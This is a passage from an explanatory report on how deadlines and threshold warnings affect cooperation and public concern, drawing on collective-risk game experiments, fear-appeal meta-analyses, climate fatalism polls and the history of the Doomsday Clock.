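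The experiments so far give those hypotheses little support. The German participants did not feel more helpless after reading about tipping points, and the Norwegians became slightly more concerned. The results don't support much optimism about the term either, since the increase in concern was tiny and most Norwegians could not say what a tipping point was. The experiments also did not compare "tipping point" with another name for the same process. The warning about credibility is harder to dismiss, because neither experiment could test what happens when a supposed threshold is crossed without visible consequences. Evidence on that may come soon, since warming is projected to pass 1.5°C around 2030.

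### Why a known threshold helps a group

A warning about a threshold may affect groups more than individual readers, because it changes what each member gains by contributing. Researchers study this with the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Each member of a group receives some money and can pay part of it into a common account over several rounds. If the account reaches a target by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it does not, they are likely to lose most or all of it. The payments bring no benefit other than preventing this loss.

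One version of the game, used in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), shows the conflict between individual and group interests. Six players each received $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than $120 in total, every player lost 90% of their remaining money. A player who contributed a fair share of $20 kept the other $20 if the group reached the target. A player who contributed nothing kept $40 if the other five reached it, but only $4 if they did not.

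*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) used a single-round game to test what happens when nobody knows where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each group had to contribute enough poker chips to avoid a loss of €15 per player.

Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each, representing cheap ways to cut emissions, and the next ten cost €1 each, representing expensive ones. Each chip bought earned every player in the group €0.05. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention climate change.

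When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Paying €6 to avoid losing €15 was a good bargain if everyone else did the same. When the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the group could be sure of avoiding the loss only by contributing 200, which cost each player €11. That was still in the group's interest, but each player now had a strong reason to let the others pay.

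The table shows what a player could expect to take home in each case.

| What the players contribute | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes a full share | €32.50 | €30.00 |
| One player buys only the ten cheap chips, the others contribute a full share | €22.25 for that player | €38.00 for that player |
| Everyone buys only the ten cheap chips | €20.00 | €20.00 |
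| Nobody contributes | €16.00 | €16.00 |

When the threshold is known, a player who holds back loses about €10, because the missing chips cause the whole group to fail. When the threshold is uncertain, the same player gains €8. The group still has 190 chips, so the risk of failure rises only from zero to 10%, which costs the player an expected €1.50. But if everyone reasons this way, each player ends up with €20 instead of €30.

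Game theorists call the first situation a coordination game, in which each player wants to contribute if the others will. The second is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by contributing less, although everyone would be better off if all contributed in full. Even in the coordination game, a player who expects the others to contribute nothing has no reason to contribute, because one person can buy at most 20 chips. Proposals and pledges help because they give players a reason to expect the others to contribute.

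The results mostly followed this logic. With a known threshold, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, a single player contributed far less than they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, only one of ten groups reduced its risk of the loss, and that risk was still 93%.

In the groups with an uncertain threshold, players proposed an average total of 166 chips and pledged about 158, but contributed only 77. Of these players, 82% gave less than they had pledged, while 98% of players who knew the threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged. Questionnaire answers suggested that the shortfall arose because players facing an uncertain threshold used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

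Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have this effect. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss. If this applies outside the laboratory, knowing where a threshold lies matters more for cooperation than knowing exactly how bad crossing it would be.

### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

A narrower range gives each chip more influence on the outcome. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group's total is in that range, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This saves the buyer an expected €0.15 and the whole group €1.50. Each player also earns €0.05 from every chip, which brings the benefit to €0.20 for the buyer and €2 for the group. An expensive chip costs €1, so buying one benefits the group but loses the buyer money on average.

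If the range is only 10 chips wide, the same chip reduces the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. Full contributions can therefore hold as long as the range is no wider than

loss per player / (cost of an expensive chip − return to its buyer) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with ranges on both sides of the dividing line. Each range had an average threshold of 150 and was tested with ten groups of ten.

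| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Value to the group | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | €150.50 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

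As predicted, cooperation broke down between the 145–155 and 140–160 conditions. In the 145–155 condition, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the 140–160 condition, every group suffered the loss. The figures in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups, and the two papers should not be counted as fully independent evidence.

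The dividing line at 15.8 chips is specific to this game. The formula implies that players can cooperate under more uncertainty when they have more to lose. If each player stood to lose €95 or more, full contributions could in theory hold even if the threshold might be anywhere from 100 to 200. This matters because real catastrophes could cost far more than preventing them. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large, and they said that applying the model to climate policy would require more sophisticated versions of these conditions and estimates of the real values.

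Players also cooperated more than the theory predicts. With a wide range of possible thresholds, self-interested players should have contributed nothing, but the groups averaged 77 chips, partly because the first ten chips were cheap and many players bought exactly ten. Hurlstone and colleagues reviewed another experiment in which groups facing an uncertain threshold contributed more than groups with no threshold. An uncertain tipping point may therefore produce more cooperation than a purely gradual risk, even if it rarely produces enough to avoid the danger.

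### Reducing uncertainty midway

The uncertainty that real negotiators face changes over time. For example, scientists may detect early signs that a system is approaching a tipping point, such as slower recovery after small disturbances. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such warnings can restore cooperation after a long period of uncertainty.

In the experiment, 240 people from an Australian university played the ten-round game in 40 groups of six, and each person had $40. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it was between $0 and $240. At the start of round 6, ten of these 30 groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it was between $108 and $132. All 40 groups then made new proposals and pledges.

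| Information about the threshold | Average group total | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | $119.00 | 9 of 10 |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109.40 | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124.20 | 7 of 10 |

The more precise warning significantly increased contributions in the second half of the game compared with no warning, but the less precise one did not. The difference between seven successful groups and three is not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten groups in each condition.

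Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups reached $132, the top of the narrowed range, although each player needed to contribute just $22 in total. Most groups stopped at a level that left some chance of disaster.

The successful warning gave a range of 10% either side of its midpoint. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, cooperation had already collapsed at a narrower range, about 7% either side. The two games had different stakes, costs and numbers of rounds, so scientists have no single level of precision to aim for.

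Hurlstone and colleagues report that groups in earlier experiments with a known threshold were much more likely to succeed when players could exchange pledges during the game. Requiring groups to reach an intermediate target halfway through modestly increased their chances of reaching the final one. This suggests that milestones may be useful for public deadlines, although the players in that experiment faced a real penalty for missing the intermediate target.

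### The dilemma for scientists and negotiators

A sharp threshold helps people coordinate, but scientists can rarely give one without overstating what they know. The estimated tipping point for the Atlantic circulation ranges from 1.4°C to 8.0°C of warming, or 70% either side of the midpoint. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about dangerous thresholds can never be reduced to near zero because the causes of abrupt climate change involve inherent unknowns.

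A limit that negotiators agree on, such as the 2°C in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, does not deter anyone in the way that the €15 loss did, because nothing in particular happens when the world crosses it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggested that this is why negotiators wanted scientists to determine the threshold, since only a natural danger would be a credible threat. A scientific body that presented a negotiated limit as a physical one might improve coordination for a while, but it would also raise the false alarm that Kopp and colleagues described.

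Climate negotiations resemble the games with an uncertain threshold. Governments have agreed on ambitious limits and then pledged smaller cuts than those limits require. The resemblance is weak evidence that uncertainty causes this shortfall, because governments also differ in wealth, exposure to climate damage and the power of their fossil-fuel industries, whereas the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were identical.

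Treaties can create the missing incentive themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg gave the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not take part. If a country loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join once it expects others to join. This incentive can exist even if no one knows where a natural threshold lies.

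### From quantities to dates

These games test how much people contribute, so applying their results to calendar deadlines is an inference. In the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, every group knew the game would end after round 10. The researchers varied only what the groups knew about the amount required.

For climate change, a limit on emissions can also be expressed as a deadline, as carbon clocks do. A government that doubts the carbon budget has the same reason to free-ride whether the limit is given in tonnes or in years.

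The logic can also apply to risks that have no budget. Suppose ten countries must finish a joint safeguard before some event, or each lose 15. If they all know the event will come at the end of 2030, a country that delays completion from 2030 to 2031 causes the entire loss. If the event is equally likely to come at the end of any year from 2027 to 2036, the same delay raises the risk by only 10 percentage points. This adds 1.5 to the delaying country's expected loss, and the country may save more than that by waiting.

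Unlike a quantity, a date can also affect when people start work. This effect was absent from Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where contributing early had no advantage. People may put off work until just before a known date, but any delay is risky when the date is uncertain. A vague deadline could therefore weaken the incentive to contribute a fair share but strengthen the incentive to start early. Which effect is larger probably depends on how long the work takes and whether the countries can see each other's progress.

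## When a deadline produces fatalism

Players in the collective-risk games knew they could prevent the loss by contributing enough, but people who hear a public deadline may doubt that anything would be enough. Critics of countdowns argue that this doubt turns alarm into fatalism. The best-known theory of how this could happen comes from research on fear appeals. Experiments support the theory's prediction that frightening messages work better when they offer a solution, but there is much less evidence that such messages backfire without one.

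### Controlling the danger or the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some fear appeals fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applied it to warnings about environmental and technological risks. According to the model, people respond to a warning in three steps.

1. They judge the threat: how severe it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop paying attention.
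2. If the threat seems serious, they judge whether they can avert it. This depends on response efficacy and on self-efficacy, the belief that they are able to carry out the recommended action. If the message does not cover these points, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs.
3. If they think they can avert the threat, they try to control the danger, for example by changing their behaviour. If they don't, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the message as manipulation.

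Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer, illustrates the first step. When American officials recommended cheap, simple home tests in 1988, they got little response because most people assumed their own homes were safe. Witte's example of fear control is someone who believes they are at risk of skin cancer but thinks "it's too late for me" and tries not to think about it.

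Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines what kind of response they have. Witte used the term "critical point" for the level at which threat begins to outweigh efficacy. People who are confident in a solution never reach it, however frightening the message. People with moderate confidence act more as the threat grows, until it seems insurmountable and they give up.

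The model has two weaknesses when applied to public deadlines. Threat and efficacy have no common unit, so nobody can calculate the critical point in advance. If a message works, a supporter can always say that efficacy must have been high enough. The model also treats some political action as a failure to cope. Witte listed angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor as a form of fear control, along with denial and avoidance. But when only a government or a company can reduce a risk, protest may be one of the few useful things an ordinary person can do.

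### What fear appeals do on average

The largest test of these ideas is a meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015). It combined the results of experiments from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none.

On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The average recipient was therefore more in line with the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

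| Comparison | Average effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message included an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message had no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Environmental or social topic | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
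| Highly frightening versus moderately frightening message | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

An efficacy statement tells people that the recommended action works or that they can carry it out. Fear appeals with such a statement had about twice the effect of those without one, but both kinds worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested many features of messages, recommended actions and audiences, and found none that made fear appeals backfire on average. Raising fear beyond a moderate level brought no further benefit and did no detectable harm.

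Results varied widely around these averages. In one pair of samples with almost 280 people each, the fear appeal had no effect without an efficacy statement (−0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81). A few small samples showed clear harm when efficacy was low. The comparison between messages with and without efficacy statements is also partly correlational, because the two groups of experiments differed in other ways.

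In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) distinguished fear appeals that don't mention whether the recommended action works from those that cast doubt on it. Fear appeals stating that the action worked had an average effect of 0.35, and those with no such information had an effect of 0.18. Those that cast doubt on the action still had a positive effect of 0.23, based on 17 comparisons.

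The doubts raised in these experiments were mild, so the results do not establish that a "too late" message would be harmless. One message warned that people could become infected with HIV even while using a condom. A reader could reasonably conclude that condoms were imperfect but worth using, whereas "it is too late" implies that there is no reason to act.

A stricter analysis found less support for fear appeals. *Threatening communication* (2013), by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31. Across the meta-analyses, frightening messages work better when they offer a solution. The results differ on whether a frightening message without one has a small effect or none, and six experiments are too few to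 settle the question.

This evidence is mainly about health, the topic of 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed. Their average effect for environmental messages was 0.06, compared with the 0.24 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for environmental and social topics. One likely reason is that Bigsby and Albarracín counted only intentions and behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues included attitudes, which are often easier to change. Even in health, researchers seldom measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that did. In that experiment, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

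### Three messages about time

A deadline can affect both judgements in Witte's model. As the date approaches, the threat seems closer and people have fewer options. Suppose they know of three measures, which take ten years, five years and one year to work. With 12 years left, all three could help. With three years left, only the fastest could, and with six months left, none could. A shorter deadline may therefore increase perceived threat while reducing response efficacy, so the model's predictions differ between messages.

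| Message | Perceived threat | Response efficacy | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time remains ("we have 12 years to act") | Higher than with no deadline | High if people know of an action that would work in time | Action |
| Time is nearly gone ("we have one year left") | Higher still | Depends on whether any known action is fast enough | Action or avoidance |
| It is too late ("the chance has gone") | Very high | None | Avoidance, denial or resignation |

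A deadline of any length can produce fatalism if people think the solution will take longer. A day is plenty of time to leave the path of a hurricane, but a decade may be too short to rebuild a country's energy system. A campaigner who shortens a deadline to create urgency may therefore also need to suggest an action that takes less time.

Further emissions cuts would still be worthwhile if the world missed the 1.5°C limit, but a deadline for action makes the value of acting seem to depend on one date. When that date passes, anyone who took the deadline literally has reason to conclude that it is too late to act, even if nobody says so.

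### How many people think it is too late

Polls of adults in the United States and Canada suggest that around one in ten believe it is too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally* reported a survey of 1,126 American adults in December 2025, in which 9% said it was already too late. The most common answer, from 40%, was that people could still avoid the worst effects, but only with drastic changes.

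Many respondents were pessimistic without being fatalistic. About 47% expected to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetime, and a quarter thought it was likely to cause human extinction. Most of them must have thought something could still prevent the worst.

The share of people who appear fatalistic depends on the question. In May 2025, the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication asked 1,040 American adults whether they agreed that it was already too late to do anything about global warming, and 60% disagreed (*Climate Change in the American Mind*, 2025). The fatalistic minority could therefore be much larger than YouGov's 9%, although Yale's statement was more extreme. People may agree with a statement that they would not choose from a list of alternatives.

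In July 2025, the well-known Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki said in an interview that the fight against climate change was lost. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* reported a survey of 1,431 Canadians carried out several weeks later. About 11–12% believed that climate action no longer mattered, but respondents guessed on average that 42% of the population held that view.

This misperception could discourage action. In the games with a known threshold, players had reason to contribute only if they expected others to. Someone who believes four in ten people have given up may decide their own effort would be wasted, even if they don't think it is too late.

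About 18% of the Canadians remembered Suzuki's statement. Of these, 54% had discussed it with people in their community, and their most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have felt helpless anyway. Ross called for research into whether such beliefs affect climate action.

Fatalistic language seems much more common among young people. In *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (2021), Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Ritchie recounted in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change* that 56% said humanity was doomed and three-quarters said the future was frightening. But the survey statement about doom did not include the claim that action was useless, so a young activist could agree with it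 and still go to a protest. The 56% is therefore not directly comparable with the 9% in the YouGov poll.

### Fatalistic beliefs and behaviour

*I have no future*, a 2025 article by Stuart, argues that doomism, the belief that climate breakdown is now inevitable, leads to despair and undermines action. In two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, those who believed that climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour or be willing to pay to address it.

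Fatalism may make people less willing to act, but these surveys cannot establish that. People who dislike the cost of climate policy might find it convenient to believe that nothing will work. Distrust of government could also cause both fatalism and unwillingness to pay. Even if fatalism reduces action, countdowns may not cause the fatalism. The young people Hickman and colleagues surveyed were more distressed if they thought their governments were failing to respond, which suggests a possible source of despair that has little to do with deadlines.

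Distress is also different from fatalism. In the YouGov survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that concern about climate change caused them distress (36% versus 9%) and that it had made them reconsider their lifestyle (58% versus 16%). Political views probably explain much of this pattern, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that distress generally leads to inaction.

A British study shows how easily a correlation can be mistaken for an effect. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 adults a simulated social media feed with four "doom" headlines about climate change, four standard climate headlines and four headlines on other subjects. Half of the participants had first watched a short video about emotional manipulation in headlines. Everyone then rated how manipulative the climate headlines were,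 from 1 to 7, and how often they intended to take various environmental actions, from 1 to 5.

Participants who had not seen the video rated the doom headlines at 4.4 and the standard ones at 3.3. Each additional point of perceived manipulation in the doom headlines was associated with intentions 0.13 points lower. O'Boyle and colleagues concluded that doom messages may undermine people's intentions and that communicators should reconsider using them.

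The study's experiment does not support this conclusion. The video led participants to rate doom headlines as 0.94 points more manipulative. If perceived manipulation reduced intentions at the rate the correlation suggests, intentions should have fallen by about 0.12 points. Instead, they were 0.04 points higher in the group that saw the video (95% confidence interval about −0.07 to 0.15). The video may have encouraged people in some other way that hid a fall. A simpler explanation is that people who distrust climate messages also intend to do less about climate change. Right-leaning participants rated both kinds of climate headline as more manipulative than left-leaning participants did. Everyone saw the doom headlines, so the study could not test how the headlines themselves affected intentions.

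### Experiments that looked for despair

The experiments that most closely resemble a public deadline have not found despair. Readers of the "12 years" article felt more able to act than people who had read nothing, and the German participants who read about abrupt climate change did not lose confidence that action would work. Witte's model can explain the first result, because the article said there was still time for meaningful action. For the same reason, that result is not evidence of how people respond when told it is too late.

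The 63-country study included a harsher message, a set of "doom and gloom" statements about the effects of climate change. In Scientific American, members of the research team wrote that this message was highly effective at getting people to share climate information. It did not change belief in climate change or overall support for climate policy, and it reduced the effort people put into the tree-planting task. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that it also reduced policy support among people sceptical of climate change.

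The drop in tree planting is the best experimental evidence for the critics' view, but it is ambiguous. About half of the 11 exercises reduced tree planting, so gloom cannot be the only cause, and fatigue may have contributed. A later study of some of the same exercises, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification*, found some evidence that the gloomy message instead increased people's motivation to make an effort.

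Frightening messages can also produce denial. *Apocalypse Soon?*, by Feinberg and Willer, described two experiments on dire warnings about global warming. The results supported the explanation that such warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting that global warming is real. Denial differs from fatalism, the belief that a problem has no solution, but both give people a reason to do nothing. A study that measures only hopelessness would miss the people who deny the problem.

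Average results could also hide harm to a minority. Suppose that a countdown lowers policy support by one point among the 10% of people most inclined to fatalism and raises it by 0.2 points among everyone else. Average support would rise by 0.08 points, which would look like a small benefit. To detect the harm, researchers would have to measure fatalism beforehand and recruit enough fatalistic people.

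A countdown with several years left probably does not make most people despair. The evidence for this is much weaker when messages say or imply that the chance to act has gone. A more direct test may come from *Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025), a registered plan for a large US survey experiment on beliefs about society's long-term future, including the expected effects of climate change. The plan lists an end date of January 2027.

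### Very short deadlines, repetition and lack of control

Witte's model predicts that fatalism becomes more likely when less time remains than people think a solution needs. The deadline experiments used intervals of at least seven years, so they may have missed the part of a countdown when fatalism is most likely.

Evidence on repetition is also limited. Of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues could classify by timing, 194 came from experiments that measured the outcome on the same day as the message. The 27 samples measured more than two weeks later also showed positive effects, so a fear appeal's influence does not always fade quickly. But someone who follows the news may encounter climate deadlines for years while seeing little change in emissions. Each new warning might remind them that earlier ones did not lead to enough action, which could reduce response efficacy even if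 every warning is accurate.

The most important difference between health threats and technological risks may be how much one person can do about them. Health messages usually recommend something people can do for themselves, such as getting vaccinated, which protects them even if nobody else does it. One person's emissions cuts have almost no effect on the climate, and people have even less direct control over nuclear weapons or the development of advanced AI. They can vote, protest or write to a politician, but they may doubt that this would change a government's or company's decision before the deadline. Research on nuclear anxiety offers some evidence of how people live with this kind of threat.

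An experiment could test these conditions together by giving different groups a deadline of ten years, two years or six months, or one that has already passed. Half of each group would also read about a specific collective action and how quickly it had worked in the past. If Witte's model is right, this information should matter more as the deadline gets shorter, until too little time is left for the action to work.

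## Nuclear countdowns and public concern since 1947

Public warnings about nuclear weapons are decades older than any climate deadline. The best known, the Doomsday Clock, gives no date, but others did, and some of those dates passed long ago. The warnings span nearly 80 years, long enough to show whether public concern rises and falls with them.

### How the Bulletin sets the Clock

The Clock began as a magazine cover. In 1947, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf for a design. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because the position "suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The hands first moved in 1949, to three minutes to midnight, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Even then, the editors declined to make the Clock an event deadline,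 writing that they were not telling Americans to expect bombs within a month or a year.

The editor Eugene Rabinowitch chose the Doomsday Clock's setting himself until his death in 1973. Today a board of 18 experts meets twice a year, consults colleagues and announces the setting in late January, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* that the experts must put nuance aside and judge whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

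No formula converts that judgement into minutes. In Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a blog post from early 2016, the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, described the setting as the best judgement of top experts but would not reveal how they reach it. The Clock therefore shows whether the board thinks one year is more dangerous than another, but does not give a probability for either. Readers easily miss this distinction, and 24/7 Wall St. (2023), a financial news site, told its audience that the Clock measures the probability of catastrophe.

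The Bulletin has moved the hands 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight. The table gives the main settings.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Artist's choice |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Collapse of talks between the superpowers |
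| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; climate change counted for the first time |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | Climate and arms control talks |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and inaction on climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Decline of arms control, climate change and disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
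| 2025 | 89 seconds | Failure of governments to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry between major powers and failure of leadership |

The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. It stood at seven minutes to midnight, which the psychologist Steven Pinker has pointed out was further from midnight than in the much calmer year of 2007. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) noted that the crisis began and ended within days, too quickly for the Clock to respond. The Bulletin's explanation, reposted by TRANSCEND, is that too little was known at the time. Rabinowitch said that the Clock should reflect basic changes in a continuous danger, not every turn in international politics. That purpose is coherent, but an indicator designed for it cannot warn anyone of a crisis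 as it develops.

### Little room left on the scale

Langsdorf drew only the last 15 minutes of the hour on the clock face, as National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75* explained, so the 17-minute setting of 1991 did not fit. There is now little room left before midnight, because the Clock has stood at three minutes or less since January 2015, its longest such period. The 2016 blog post in Scientific American predicted that the board would run out of minutes and have to count in seconds, which it began doing in 2020.

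The Doomsday Clock's moves have become much smaller. The four moves since 2018 total 35 seconds, compared with seven minutes for the 1991 move alone. They are also small as a share of the time left before midnight. The 1949 move removed 57% of it, and the 2025 move removed 1%. A reader cannot tell whether the world deteriorated much less in 2024 than in 1949 or whether the board was leaving room for later moves.

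The Bulletin explained the one-second move in 2025 by saying that the world was already so close to catastrophe that even a second should count as a sign of extreme danger. If so, the size of a move is no longer informative, because small and large moves both mean "extreme danger". National Geographic summed up a common complaint that if everything is a crisis, nothing is. This is plausible, but it is still a guess about how audiences behave.

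The Clock also combines threats that develop at very different speeds. A nuclear war could happen within hours, while the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more to melt. If the risk of war fell and the climate outlook worsened, the hands might stay where they were, and nobody outside the board could tell from the Clock that anything had changed.

In a statement quoted in WBHM's *The Doomsday Clock has never been closer to metaphorical midnight* (2025), the Bulletin defended the Clock as a diagnosis, comparing itself to a doctor who considers symptoms and measurements and then judges what could happen without treatment. Bronson argued that a simple, blunt image reaches people whom technical language puts off. Both points have merit, and the second probably explains why the Clock has survived so long. The comparison with a doctor is imperfect, though, because a patient can ask which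 test result led to the diagnosis.

Vaidyanathan (2022), in *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*, described how a sympathetic Stanford University debating team spent hours in the Bulletin's archives without finding out how many seconds any particular event had added to or removed from the Doomsday Clock. The team wanted a published guide to how events translate into seconds. Vaidyanathan, who worked for a member of the board, thought a more open process might even allow the seconds to correspond to probabilities.

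Such a guide might also help with hostile readers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) called on the US Congress to repudiate President Trump's "war on renewable energy". *The Doomsday Clock and the Politics of Manufactured Panic* (2026), published the same day by the conservative American site PJ Media, argued that the Clock used to follow observable decisions about nuclear weapons but no longer did. Without published criteria, a reader who supports Trump cannot easily separate the board's assessment of danger from its disagreement with him.

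### What can be shown about its effect

Each move of the Clock makes headlines around the world, and the Clock draws more daily visitors than anything else on the Bulletin's website. According to the Scientific American post, it was among the top trending topics on Twitter that day, but probably no one would be tweeting about it the next.

There is little evidence of any further effect. In January 2018, YouGov (2018) asked 4,535 American adults how the Clock's move to two minutes to midnight would affect political figures around the world. No more than 36% chose any one answer. The question was about what people expected of politicians, so the poll cannot show whether the Clock changed anyone's own concern or any politician's decisions.

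Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Relationship between Doomsday Clock and Patterns of Mortality* described a comparison, published by the Bulletin, of the Clock's settings with American health data. In that comparison, settings nearer midnight were associated with more deaths from Alzheimer's disease, suicide, accidents, and alcohol and drug disorders, but fewer from cancer, HIV and diabetes.

Trends over time explain both groups of results better than an effect of the Clock, which would have to both harm people and protect them from HIV. Since 1991 the hands have moved towards midnight every time but once, so almost anything that rose or fell steadily over the same period will correlate with them. Better drugs reduced HIV deaths from the mid-1990s, for example, while an ageing population raised deaths from Alzheimer's.

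The researchers called their work a first step, but some coverage went further. In *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being*, Smaglik acknowledged that correlation is not causation but told readers who felt down as the Clock advanced that they were not alone. The opening summary of Psychiatric Times' *It Is 85 Seconds to a Midnight Global Catastrophe* (2026) mentioned only causes of death that had increased.

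An experiment that showed some people the Clock and others the same warning without it would be far more informative. Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin to study the Clock's effect on the public systematically. The nearest experiment, *Nuclear weapons risk communication* (2021), tested advice on what to do in a nuclear attack. People who saw any version of the advice were more confident and better at recalling the recommended action, which strengthened their intention to act. The Clock offers ordinary people much less to do, since most of the steps in the 2026 statement are for governments, and citizens are asked to insist on them.

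### Fear without action

The social psychologist Susan Fiske found, in reviews published in 1986 and 1987, that most people during the Cold War considered nuclear war quite likely but rarely thought about it. *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* (Lytle and Karl, 2020) recounts that her 1986 review covered more than 50 studies going back to 1945. On average, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at between one in three and one in two. They expected almost total destruction, but most did not report worrying about it.

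Fiske's 1987 article examined why most Americans did nothing to bring about a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, although they favoured one. Activists differed partly in believing that ordinary citizens could influence policy. This difference is close to what Witte's model of fear appeals predicts.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had another explanation. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bombing, many of whom had stopped feeling anything amid the horror. He called this "psychic numbing", and later argued that whole societies living under the nuclear threat protected themselves in a similar way. The idea was influential but is hard to test with surveys, because someone who has suppressed their fear and someone who has none will both say they don't worry. Fiske's explanation is easier to test, since it implies that more people will act if they see an action that could work.

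Lytle and Karl's own surveys suggest that perceived risk has hardly changed since. In the spring and summer of 2018 they asked two samples of Americans, 2,050 and 1,479 people, how likely they were to be affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime. The averages were 43.7 and 44.2 out of 100. The first meeting between President Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un took place between the two surveys and had no visible effect on the average.

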